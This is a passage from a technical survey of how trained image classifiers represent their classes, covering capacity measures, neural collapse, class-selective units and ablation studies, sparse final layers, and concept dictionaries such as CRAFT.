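where $D$ and $R$ again come from the anchor points. The new quantity $\Psi$, called utility, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how efficiently the layer has compressed its classes. With $\Psi = 1$, the ratio $P/N_{\text{crit}}$ is the capacity formula given earlier. Utility approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to points, because this compresses them more than separation requires.

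A network can fit its training data mainly by adjusting its final weights, while its hidden layers hardly change. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) used capacity to measure how much the hidden layers learn. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how quickly the hidden layers learned relative to the final weights. Test accuracy improved whether the hidden layers learned a little or a lot, but capacity grew more in networks whose hidden layers had learned more.

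High capacity is not always desirable. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 with many settings. All the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly and scored between 88 and 95 percent on test images. Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last hidden layer to recognise the 100 new classes in CIFAR-100. Networks whose original classes had low dimension and low utility did worse on the new classes, and dimension and utility predicted this performance better than test accuracy did.

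They then tested the rule on public ImageNet models that come with two sets of weights, an older set and a newer, more accurate one. For 14 architectures, dimension and utility clearly favoured one set, which was the older one in all but one case. Across nine new datasets, this choice was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 percent), while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37 percent. The rule worked much better for convolutional networks (80 of 99 comparisons) than for vision transformers (12 of 27). It did not hold for corrupted photographs of the original classes, where ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

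Li and colleagues suggest why high dimension might help with new classes even though it lowers capacity. Suppose a learner averages a few examples of a new animal and then assigns each test image to the nearest average. With so few examples, the average is slightly off, and each test image also deviates from the true centre. In a cloud with many dimensions, these two errors usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they seldom combine to cause a mistake.

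Most published figures are averages over classes, so a low average dimension does not guarantee that the cloud of zebra activations is compact. None of these measures shows what varies within that cloud.

### Neural collapse

If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the clouds in the last hidden layer can shrink almost to points. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this on seven image datasets, including ImageNet, with three families of convolutional network. Neural collapse has four properties:

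- **Variability collapse.** The activations of each class converge on the class mean, so the covariance within classes goes to zero.
- **Equal spacing.** Measured from the overall mean $\mu_G$, the class means become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes.
- **Alignment.** The final weight vector of each class points in the same direction as its centred mean, $\mu_c - \mu_G$.
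- **Nearest-mean decisions.** The network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the input's activations.

Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two centred means is about 96 degrees, and with 1,000, it is just over 90. Mathematicians call the general arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

Collapse removes the disagreement between the different class directions. When all classes have the same number of images, the difference of means used earlier is just a rescaled version of the centred class mean:

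$$\mu_{\text{zebra}} - \mu_{\text{rest}} = \frac{C}{C-1}\,(\mu_{\text{zebra}} - \mu_G)$$

In a collapsed layer, the direction found by averaging zebra activations is also the direction of the network's own weights $w_{\text{zebra}}$. This one direction is therefore decodable, typical of zebras and used by the network. Averaging recovers a real part of the network, but an engineer could already have read it from the final weights.

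Ordinary training often stops short of this state. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, attribute this to the lengths of the vectors, because a network can reduce its training loss by making its logits larger without improving the angles between classes. They therefore design the training to produce a single direction per class. They rescale all activations and class weights to length 1, so that only angles count, and introduce two new losses. One compares each class's weight vector with every image in a training batch. The other also separates the force that draws an image towards its class from the force that pushes classes apart. On four benchmarks, the networks came within 5 percent of full collapse on the standard measures and were more accurate than networks trained with the usual loss.

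The same networks did better on new tasks, with an average relative improvement of 5.5 percent. This seems to conflict with the finding that heavy compression predicts poor transfer. An important difference is that Koromilas and colleagues changed the loss function, while Chou and colleagues compared networks trained by more conventional recipes. The theory of Li and colleagues is compatible with both results, because a greater distance between class centres also helps with new classes and might outweigh the reduction in dimension.

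### Collapse below the last layer

In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) looked for the same properties in every layer of three networks trained on five small image datasets. Most layers showed some collapse, which usually grew with depth. The spread within classes shrank mainly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening through to the last layer. Choosing the nearest class mean gave the same answers as the whole network in an early layer for handwritten digits, but only in the final layers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, training also did not clearly reduce the spread within classes. All these measurements used training images.

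Other experiments give broadly similar results. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in networks deeper than a certain threshold, the nearest-mean rule separates the classes almost perfectly in all the top layers. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a small network trained on 1,000 digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, followed by the layer before it.

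The theory is less settled. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a pattern for networks without activation functions, in which each layer reduces the ratio of within-class to between-class spread by the same factor and the total reduction depends mainly on the network's depth divided by its width. The levelling off that Parker and colleagues saw does not fit this pattern, so real networks must differ from the model in some way that affects it.

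Equal spacing may not be the best arrangement for a deep network. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies a model in which a stack of plain matrices turns freely adjustable activations into logits. Equal spacing for ten classes needs nine dimensions. A matrix of total size 1 that acts equally on nine directions multiplies each by 0.33, while one that acts on only two multiplies each by 0.71. This difference compounds over many layers, so arrangements with fewer dimensions produce larger logits from weights of the same total size. In the limit of great depth, the best arrangement found places the class means around a circle, like the corners of a regular polygon. The paper also shows that wide, randomly initialised networks initially move towards equal spacing, which may be why full collapse is common in practice.

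### Unequal classes and language models

Papyan and colleagues gave every class the same number of training images, but real datasets are rarely balanced. Koromilas and colleagues note that classes of unequal size distort the regular arrangement and slow down collapse. If a dataset has a hundred horse images for every zebra image, there is little reason to expect the two class means to be equally long or equally far from the others.

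Language models are a more extreme case because their classes, the tokens (words or parts of words) that can come next, far outnumber the dimensions in a layer. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) divided the variance of activations near the output of 14 models into three parts. In 13 of them, variation between contexts that lead to the same next token made up 79 to 91 percent of the total. Differences between tokens in the same broad category accounted for 4 to 13 percent, and differences between categories for 4 to 12 percent. These shares hardly varied with model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

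Abrahao argues that this spread stores information rather than being unfinished collapse. If the best choice among a category's tokens depends on the context, the activations for that category cannot all be identical. For two categories, Abrahao proves that the activations within a category must differ by at least an amount proportional to the information that context provides about the token. An image classifier that only has to output "zebra" does not need to keep the activations for different zebra photographs apart.

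Abrahao also identifies a flaw in some evidence for collapse. Centred means add up to zero, so if they all have the same length, the average cosine between them equals $-1/(C-1)$ whatever the network has learned. Evidence for equal spacing must show that the individual cosines are close to one another. Parker and colleagues averaged the deviation of each pair from the expected value, so their result does not have this flaw.

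### What is left of a class after collapse

In a fully collapsed layer, every zebra photograph produces the same vector, whether the animal was running or standing and whether the network recognised it by its stripes or by the grass. The vectors for different classes are also equally spaced, so zebras are exactly as far from horses as from buses, and the distances no longer reflect which classes are similar. Methods for finding concepts or clusters within a class would find none in such a layer, and no later layer could recover the lost information.

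Real layers do not collapse that far. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the standard measures, the last hidden layer collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues clustered the activations to reconstruct ten labels, then trained a linear probe on those labels. The probe identified the original classes of test images with 93 percent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

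So a small remaining spread can still carry a lot of information about the input. However, airplanes and dogs look very different, and the experiment does not show that subtler differences, such as those between two poses of a zebra, also survive. The five-label network had no reason to distinguish airplanes from dogs in its output, so this is another case where information can be decoded from the activations without evidence that the network uses it.

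The last hidden layer of a heavily trained classifier is therefore a poor choice for extracting the details of a class. An earlier layer retains more variation, but its classes are harder to separate. Images not used in training may also help, but Yang and colleagues note that previous studies disagree on whether collapse extends to them.

### Correlation graphs and silent units

Class means and covariances describe where a class lies. Another approach measures which units vary together when the network processes images of one class. *Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, November 2026) does this by building a graph for every class and layer. Each node is a unit, and the weight of the edge between two units is the absolute correlation between their activations over the training images of that class.

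To compare two graphs, they raised a threshold, deleting all connections weaker than it, and recorded the strengths at which each graph broke into more pieces. This gives a sorted list of numbers for each graph, and the distance between two graphs is the mean squared difference between their lists. To measure how stable a class's graph is, they randomly split the images of that class into two halves, drew a graph for each half and calculated the distance between the two graphs.

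Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each on four image datasets, with ten random initialisations for each. The table shows the last hidden layer before and after training. A unit counts as dead for a class if it outputs zero on every training image of that class.

| Dataset | Within-class spread relative to between-class spread | Growth in the distance between half-class graphs | Units dead for an average class (%) | Units dead for some classes but not all, after training (%) |
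|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.25 → 0.004 | 81-fold | 19 → 26 | 60 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.85 → 0.002 | 242-fold | 21 → 29 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 61-fold | 14 → 24 | 51 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 14-fold | 20 → 56 | almost 100 |

As the activations of each class gathered around their mean, the class's correlation graph became much less stable. Both can happen together because a correlation does not depend on the size of the variation. Plausibly, training removes most of the variation shared by the images of a class, so the correlations increasingly reflect the peculiarities of individual images. If so, a correlation graph from a collapsed layer would represent the class poorly, since another sample of zebras would give a different graph.

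The graphs of different classes also ended up further apart than they started, but dead units explain much of this. A dead unit's correlations are undefined, so Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set them to zero, which separates any two classes with different numbers of dead units. When they kept only units that were dead for fewer than a fifth of the classes, the distance between classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10 ended close to where it started, while on Fashion-MNIST it still grew nearly sixfold. The graphs within a class remained unstable, with increases of 47- to 217-fold on these three datasets. On CIFAR-100 the filter left only 161 units, too few for a reliable result.

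All the networks were fully connected, with ReLU units and a squared-error loss, so the findings may not carry over to convolutional networks or transformers. Activation functions that never output exactly zero would not produce dead units of this kind. Each run used only one random split of the images. The graphs changed as the geometry collapsed, but no experiment showed that one caused the other.

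Most of the dead units were inactive for some classes and active for others. A unit that is inactive on all zebras resembles the no-zebra unit in the earlier toy layer, which had no effect on the output because its outgoing weights were zero. In a collapsed network, however, such a unit should affect the output, because the weights follow the centred class means. If the unit is active on other classes, its mean activation on zebras is below its average across classes, so its weight for the zebra logit would be negative and its activity would count as evidence against a zebra.

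## Neurons and filters that respond to one class

A class-selective unit responds to one class, such as zebras, and to little else. If every class had such a unit, extracting a class's representation would only require finding that unit. However, a unit's selectivity does not determine how much weight the final layer gives it or how much removing it damages the network, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether selective units matter.

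### Measuring selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a selectivity index from neuroscience. To compute it for one unit, average the unit's activation over the test images of each class. In a convolutional network, first average each feature map into one number. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest class average and $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the mean of all the other class averages, the index is

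$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{others}}}$$

For ReLU units, it runs from 0, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active on only one class. A unit that is inactive on every class scores 0 by convention.

In the earlier toy layer, where a quarter of the photographs are brightly lit, the animal unit averages 2.25 on zebras, 1.25 on horses and 0.25 on buses. The mean for horses and buses is 0.75, so its index is (2.25 − 0.75)/(2.25 + 0.75) = 0.5. The light unit averages 0.25 on every class and scores 0, but removing it causes the network to misclassify bright horses as zebras. The no-zebra unit scores 0.33, even though the network's output does not depend on it.

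When there are many classes, a high index is also weaker evidence that a unit responds to only one of them. Suppose a unit averages 10 on each of ten animal classes in ImageNet and 0 on the other 990. If one of the ten is taken as the top class, the mean over the remaining 999 is 0.09, and the unit scores 0.98. A unit can even score 1, the maximum, by responding to one zebra photograph in a hundred and to nothing else.

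Morcos and colleagues note the opposite problem, that a unit carrying a little information about every class scores low. So they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results. Selectivity rose with depth in their networks. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made units less selective but increased their mutual information with the class.

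### Ranking units by their final weights

The selectivity index takes no account of what the network does with a unit's activation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, which ranks the units of the last convolutional layer by the weight that the final layer gives them for a class. It requires a network that averages each feature map and passes the averages straight to the final layer. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at one location of its map, the logit of class $c$ is, apart from the bias and a constant factor,

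$$z_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_k(x,y)$$

The grid $M_c$ is the class activation map, which shows how much each location adds to the logit. The map for barbells highlights the plates at the ends of the bar.

This only rearranges the network's own sum, so the network certainly uses these units. The weight alone can still be misleading. A unit with a large zebra weight contributes little if it is rarely active on zebras, and a unit with the same weight for every class, like the constant unit in the toy layer, doesn't affect the decision.

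Many networks of the time had extra layers between the feature maps and the logits. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed these layers and retrained the networks, which raised the ImageNet error of VGGnet from 31.2 to 33.4 percent and that of GoogLeNet from 31.9 to 35.0 percent. AlexNet's error rose more, from 42.6 to 51.1 percent, but adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9 percent. Although classification got worse, the maps located objects well. The modified GoogLeNet was trained only on class labels, but its error in drawing boxes around objects (allowing five guesses) was 37.1 percent, close to the 34.2 percent of an AlexNet trained with boxes.

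### Choosing units by sparse regression

Earlier layers have no class weights to read off, so *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017) uses a regression on units from throughout the network.

They run every training image through the network and reduce each filter's feature map to one number, its length as a vector. They rescale the numbers within each layer, to compensate for the different sizes of layers, and join them into one long vector $x_i$ for image $i$. The layers at the very end are left out because their output is too directly related to the classes. For each class $j$, they then solve

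$$\min_{w_j} \sum_i \left(w_j \cdot x_i - l_{ij}\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_j \rVert_1 \le \mu$$

where $l_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $j$ and 0 otherwise. This is a lasso problem. The limit $\mu$ on the sum of absolute weights forces most weights to be exactly zero, and each remaining weight points to one filter in one layer.

With $\mu = 10$, the method kept between 46 and 248 units on four datasets, including handwritten digits, ImageNet and street-fashion photographs. Setting these units to zero reduced accuracy more than removing random filters did. Some selected units responded to recognisable parts of a class, such as the dark head of a Siamese cat or the fur pattern of a jaguar, and others to the background. Some units chosen for digits responded to empty space, which helps tell a 2 from a 0.

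The ablation measured accuracy averaged over all classes, so it supports the claim that the selected units matter for the network's overall accuracy, but not that the units selected for jaguars matter especially for recognizing jaguars. The regression is also a probe, so its weights may not correspond to anything the network computes. If two units carry the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and discard the other, even if the network uses both.

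### Final layers with few inputs

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, make the sparse regression part of the network. They freeze everything up to the last hidden layer, discard the final weights and fit new ones with a penalty called the elastic net:

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert_1 \right)$$

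Here $\beta$ holds the new weights. The first term makes the fit less arbitrary when units are correlated, and the second sets most of the weights to zero, as in the lasso. When $\lambda$ is very large, every weight is zero, and lowering it step by step gives increasingly dense layers. Wong and colleagues choose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy is within 5 percent of the best.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the new layer used 20 to 30 units per class instead of 2,048, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent. Accuracy fell more on a set of ten scene classes, from 83.3 to 77.4 percent. Badola, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Deep*, likewise report that the units contributing most to a class are far fewer than the layer's total.

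Keeping the original layer and looking only at its largest weights may be simpler than replacing it. Wong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by restricting both the original layer and its replacement to the ten units with the largest weights for each class, and then to all the other units.

| Final layer | All units (%) | Ten largest weights per class (%) | All other weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
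| Original | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |

The original layer spreads each class over many units, so its accuracy stays above 55 percent with either set. A list of the ten most heavily weighted units would be nearly complete for the sparse layer but would omit much of what the original layer uses.

The sparse layer was also easier for people to understand. Wong and colleagues showed online workers pictures of five units that a layer used for a class, with the units' weights but not the class name. The workers then guessed which of three images the network would give the highest probability for that class. They were right 63 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 percent for the original layer, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

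These explanations describe the modified network, and the original may reach the same answer from other units. This matters less to someone willing to deploy the modified network, which can also expose problems in the layers it shares with the original. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Using a sparse final layer, they found that the model treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, just below the threshold.

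### Does removing selective units do more harm?

To test the importance of selective units, Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured the change in loss on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective units were no more important than others on ImageNet either. In a public summary of its experiments, DeepMind (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are not more important.

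The drop in accuracy averaged over all classes is a poor way to detect a unit that matters to only one. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed individual units and recorded the damage to each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one unit in a late layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point fall in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Another unit in the same layer responded to waterfalls, and removing it cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in that layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

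The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer for comparison. This damaged every class less than removing units did, which suggests that the network concentrates class information in single units. Removing more selective units also did more damage to the worst-hit class. It was harder to predict which class that would be. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38 percent of units, far better than chance.

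In another experiment, they searched for the units whose removal most damaged a given class. Removing the top five lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a class can depend heavily on a few units in that layer. It doesn't show that those units are the ones that respond selectively to the class, because the search chose them for the damage their removal caused.

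Zhou, Sun and colleagues point out that the two sets of results are compatible. Selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance but a better guide to its importance for some class. A unit can also be important to a class without representing it. Their bed unit, for example, detects an object found in several kinds of room.

How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, greatly reduced the damage that removing any one unit could do in the layer where it was applied, presumably because it leads the network to store the same information in several places. Removing one copy may then have no effect, even if the network uses all of them. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, which examines three small image classifiers, concludes that neither a unit's activity, its selectivity, nor the damage from removing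 it is enough on its own to establish its importance.

### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, looked for class-specific neurons in a transformer that had learned from unlabelled sound. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For each neuron, they found the fraction of clips in each class on which it was active, and rescaled these fractions to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy of the result:

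$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A neuron that is active for only one class has an entropy of 0, and one that is active equally often for ten classes has an entropy of 2.3. Kawamura and colleagues discarded neurons that were rarely active, kept the 1 or 2 percent with the lowest entropy, and assigned neurons to the classes for which they were most often active. Across eight sets of labels, this gave an average of 102 neurons per class and covered almost every class. A model of the same design trained on labelled sounds had 55 per class and covered 87 percent of the classes.

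Kawamura and colleagues tested whether these neurons mattered by switching off the 22 shared by angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell on both emotions and changed little on the others, while switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. For music, however, switching off the 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, and switching off 26 random neurons changed nothing. The researchers suggest that the model had misclassified some country and pop recordings because it relied too much on those 26 neurons.

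Random neurons are a weak baseline because the method selects neurons that are often active on their class. A stricter comparison would use equally active neurons that are not selective. The audio model has no classes of its own, so a linear classifier trained on its activations made the predictions. The experiment therefore shows what that classifier relied on.

Class-specific neurons may not represent the classes as people understand them. Kawamura and colleagues compared two datasets that both contain coughs. The neurons specific to coughs in one dataset overlapped more with the other dataset's neurons for dogs than with its neurons for coughing, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks.

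### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot reveal whether the network could have managed without selective units from the start. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They averaged the selectivity index over all units and layers except the output, and included it in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\, \overline{\text{SI}}$$

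A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ordinary training gave an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. A moderate penalty lowered the index to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, removing almost all of a ResNet-20's selectivity lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Even a small reward for selectivity lowered accuracy, and the largest reward reduced it to about 25 percent on Tiny ImageNet.

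The penalty could have just moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations. In most of the network, these also became less selective, so the penalty did more than rotate the activations. They hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which makes sense because the final layer needs some direction that separates each class, whether or not that direction lies along a unit.

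So networks do not need selective units to classify well, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that single-neuron selectivity may be a "red herring". But a normally trained network may still use its selective units, as the bed unit shows.

Selective units may also matter more during training than after it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they appear in the first few passes through the data and then become rarer, though some remain. In this early phase, removing them is harmful and penalising selectivity interferes with training. On this account, the selective units in a finished network are partly left over from a simple early solution.

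### Building class-specific filters into a network

Some researchers have tried to make networks easier to interpret by training them to have class-specific filters. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) attaches a gate to the last convolutional layer, a matrix $G$ with an entry between 0 and 1 for every pair of class and filter. In some training passes, the network multiplies each filter's feature map by the entry for the image's true class, which blocks filters that do not belong to that class. In other passes, all filters stay open. The loss penalises large total gate values, which pushes each filter towards one class or a few. After training, Liang and colleagues remove the gate and use the network normally.

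On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained this way scored 91.9 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for ordinary training. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 scored 67.8 percent, compared with 69.8 percent. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters that the gate had assigned to planes, the CIFAR-10 network could no longer recognise planes. Single filters also located objects in photographs more precisely.

The gated layer has 512 filters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a separate filter for each class was impossible. The reported gate values add up to about 1.6 per filter, or 0.8 per class, so many classes must share filters.

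*PICNN*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2024), instead learns the probability that each filter belongs to each class. For every training image, it uses these probabilities to switch filters on or off at random. The same final classifier then classifies the image twice, once using all the filters and once using only those that are on. When Guo and colleagues used the true label to choose the filters, the loss on the second classification quickly fell to almost zero, presumably because the choice of filters revealed the label. They solved this by using the class predicted in the first classification instead. The gate of Liang and colleagues uses the true label during training and may leak it in a similar way.

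The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with all its filters, with only the cluster assigned to the relevant class, and with all filters except that cluster.

| Dataset | Training | All filters (%) | Only the cluster (%) | Without the cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Ordinary | 95.2 | 58.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PICNN | 95.1 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Ordinary | 75.5 | 3.9 | 75.3 |
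| CIFAR-100 | PICNN | 72.4 | 70.7 | 13.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | Ordinary | 61.9 | 1.0 | 61.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PICNN | 55.5 | 51.4 | 8.2 |

The results without the cluster are the most convincing, since they show that the trained network depends on the filters assigned to a class. The separation doesn't reduce accuracy with ten classes, but it reduces it by 3 points with 100 classes and 6 points with 200. Guo and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with the earlier gate on CIFAR-10 and got only 83.0 percent accuracy, so the small gain Liang and colleagues report may depend on the network and the settings.

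Removing a cluster barely affects the ordinary networks in this table, but that is weak evidence about whether they have class-specific filters, because Guo and colleagues assigned the networks' filters to clusters at random. In a fairer test, Liang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and removed the 10% of filters most active on planes, and the network could still recognise planes.

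Success in building class-specific filters is therefore little evidence about ordinary networks, because the separation comes from additional loss terms that ordinary training lacks. Good accuracy after separation also doesn't suggest that ordinary networks were already close to it, since very different arrangements can classify almost equally well. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues gave a ResNet-20 class-specific filters with no loss of accuracy, and Leavitt and Morcos removed nearly all the selectivity from the same kind of network with a loss of about 2 points.

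## Concept dictionaries fitted to one class at a time

Even when no single unit represents a class, the network may represent it through a few recurring patterns, such as legs, stripes and grass, each spread over many units. Several methods extract a dictionary of these patterns, called concepts, without labels for them. The dictionary gives more detail than a class mean because it can show that two zebra photographs contain the same patterns in different amounts.

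### One factorisation, several constraints

To build a dictionary for zebra, an engineer cuts zebra photographs into crops, runs each crop through the network up to a chosen layer and stores its activations as one row of a matrix $A$. The engineer then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to $A$:

$$A \approx ZD$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $D$ is an atom, a vector with one entry per unit. Each row of $Z$ lists how much of each atom one crop contains. A typical dictionary has 25 atoms, while the layer has hundreds or thousands of units.

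*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that many methods minimise the same squared error, $\lVert A - ZD \rVert^2$, and differ only in their constraints on $Z$ and $D$. K-means clustering requires each row of $Z$ to contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each crop belongs to exactly one cluster. A crop that shows both legs and grass has to count as one or the other.

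Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the atoms to be perpendicular but allows negative numbers. No other set of $r$ atoms gives a smaller error. However, a crop may be represented as one atom minus another, which is hard to picture as a list of parts. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both matrices, so atoms can only be added, not subtracted. This suits layers with ReLU, whose activations are never negative.

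ACE, a method from 2019, divides photographs into segments, fills the space around each segment with a fixed value, clusters the activations and discards clusters that look like outliers. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) warn in *CRAFT* that the fill can distort the activations. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) introduced ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. ICE does not use segments, and each location in the last feature maps supplies one row of $A$.

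Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, replaced the feature maps with their reconstructions and checked whether the network still gave the same answers. PCA preserved the answers best, NMF came close and k-means did worst. They still recommend NMF, because people found its atoms easier to interpret.

### What an atom adds to a logit

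In a network that averages its last feature maps and passes the averages straight to the final layer, the factorisation splits the logit of class $c$ into one term per atom:

$$z_c = \sum_j \bar{Z}_j \,(d_j \cdot w_c) + \bar{u} \cdot w_c + b_c$$

Here $\bar{Z}_j$ is the average amount of atom $d_j$ in the image, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of whatever the reconstruction misses. ICE uses $d_j \cdot w_c$ as the atom's importance.

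In a layer with three units, a dictionary might contain a legs atom (1, 0, 1) and a grass atom (0, 1, 1), and the zebra logit might have weights (1, −1, 0.5). Raising the legs coefficient by 1 then adds 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to the logit, and raising the grass coefficient by 1 adds −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A crop with coefficients of 2 for legs and 3 for grass has activations (2, 3, 5), which contribute 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to the logit. If grass appears in nearly every zebra photograph, the dictionary needs an atom for it, even though that atom lowers the zebra logit.

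The atoms may not be unique. Suppose the amounts of legs and grass in a zebra crop never differ by more than a factor of three. The atoms (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) then reconstruct every crop just as well, still without negative numbers. They add 4 and 0 to the logit, so no atom in this dictionary lowers the zebra logit. The network and its logits are unchanged, and the reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF does not guarantee a unique solution, although their results varied little between runs.

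### CRAFT, step by step

CRAFT starts by collecting the images that the network classifies as zebra, including those that don't show one, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential atoms stood for dirt and ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

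CRAFT then takes rectangular crops from the images and enlarges them to full size, which avoids ACE's artificial fill. It averages each feature map over each crop to get the rows of $A$, and applies NMF to $A$.

Some atoms mix several concepts, especially in late layers, where the activations of a class have begun to collapse. To separate them, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops in which the atom is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer into sub-atoms. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop with two groups of crops, one for an atom and one for one of its sub-atoms. People judged that the crop fitted better with the sub-atom's group about three quarters of the time.

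To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the coefficient of each atom by a separate random number $M_j$ between 0 and 1, passes the altered reconstruction through the rest of the network and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of atom $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_k \text{ with } k \neq j)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

An atom's index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other atom's multiplier is fixed. It includes the atom's interactions with other atoms. Unlike the atom's frequency, the index depends on what the network does with the atom.

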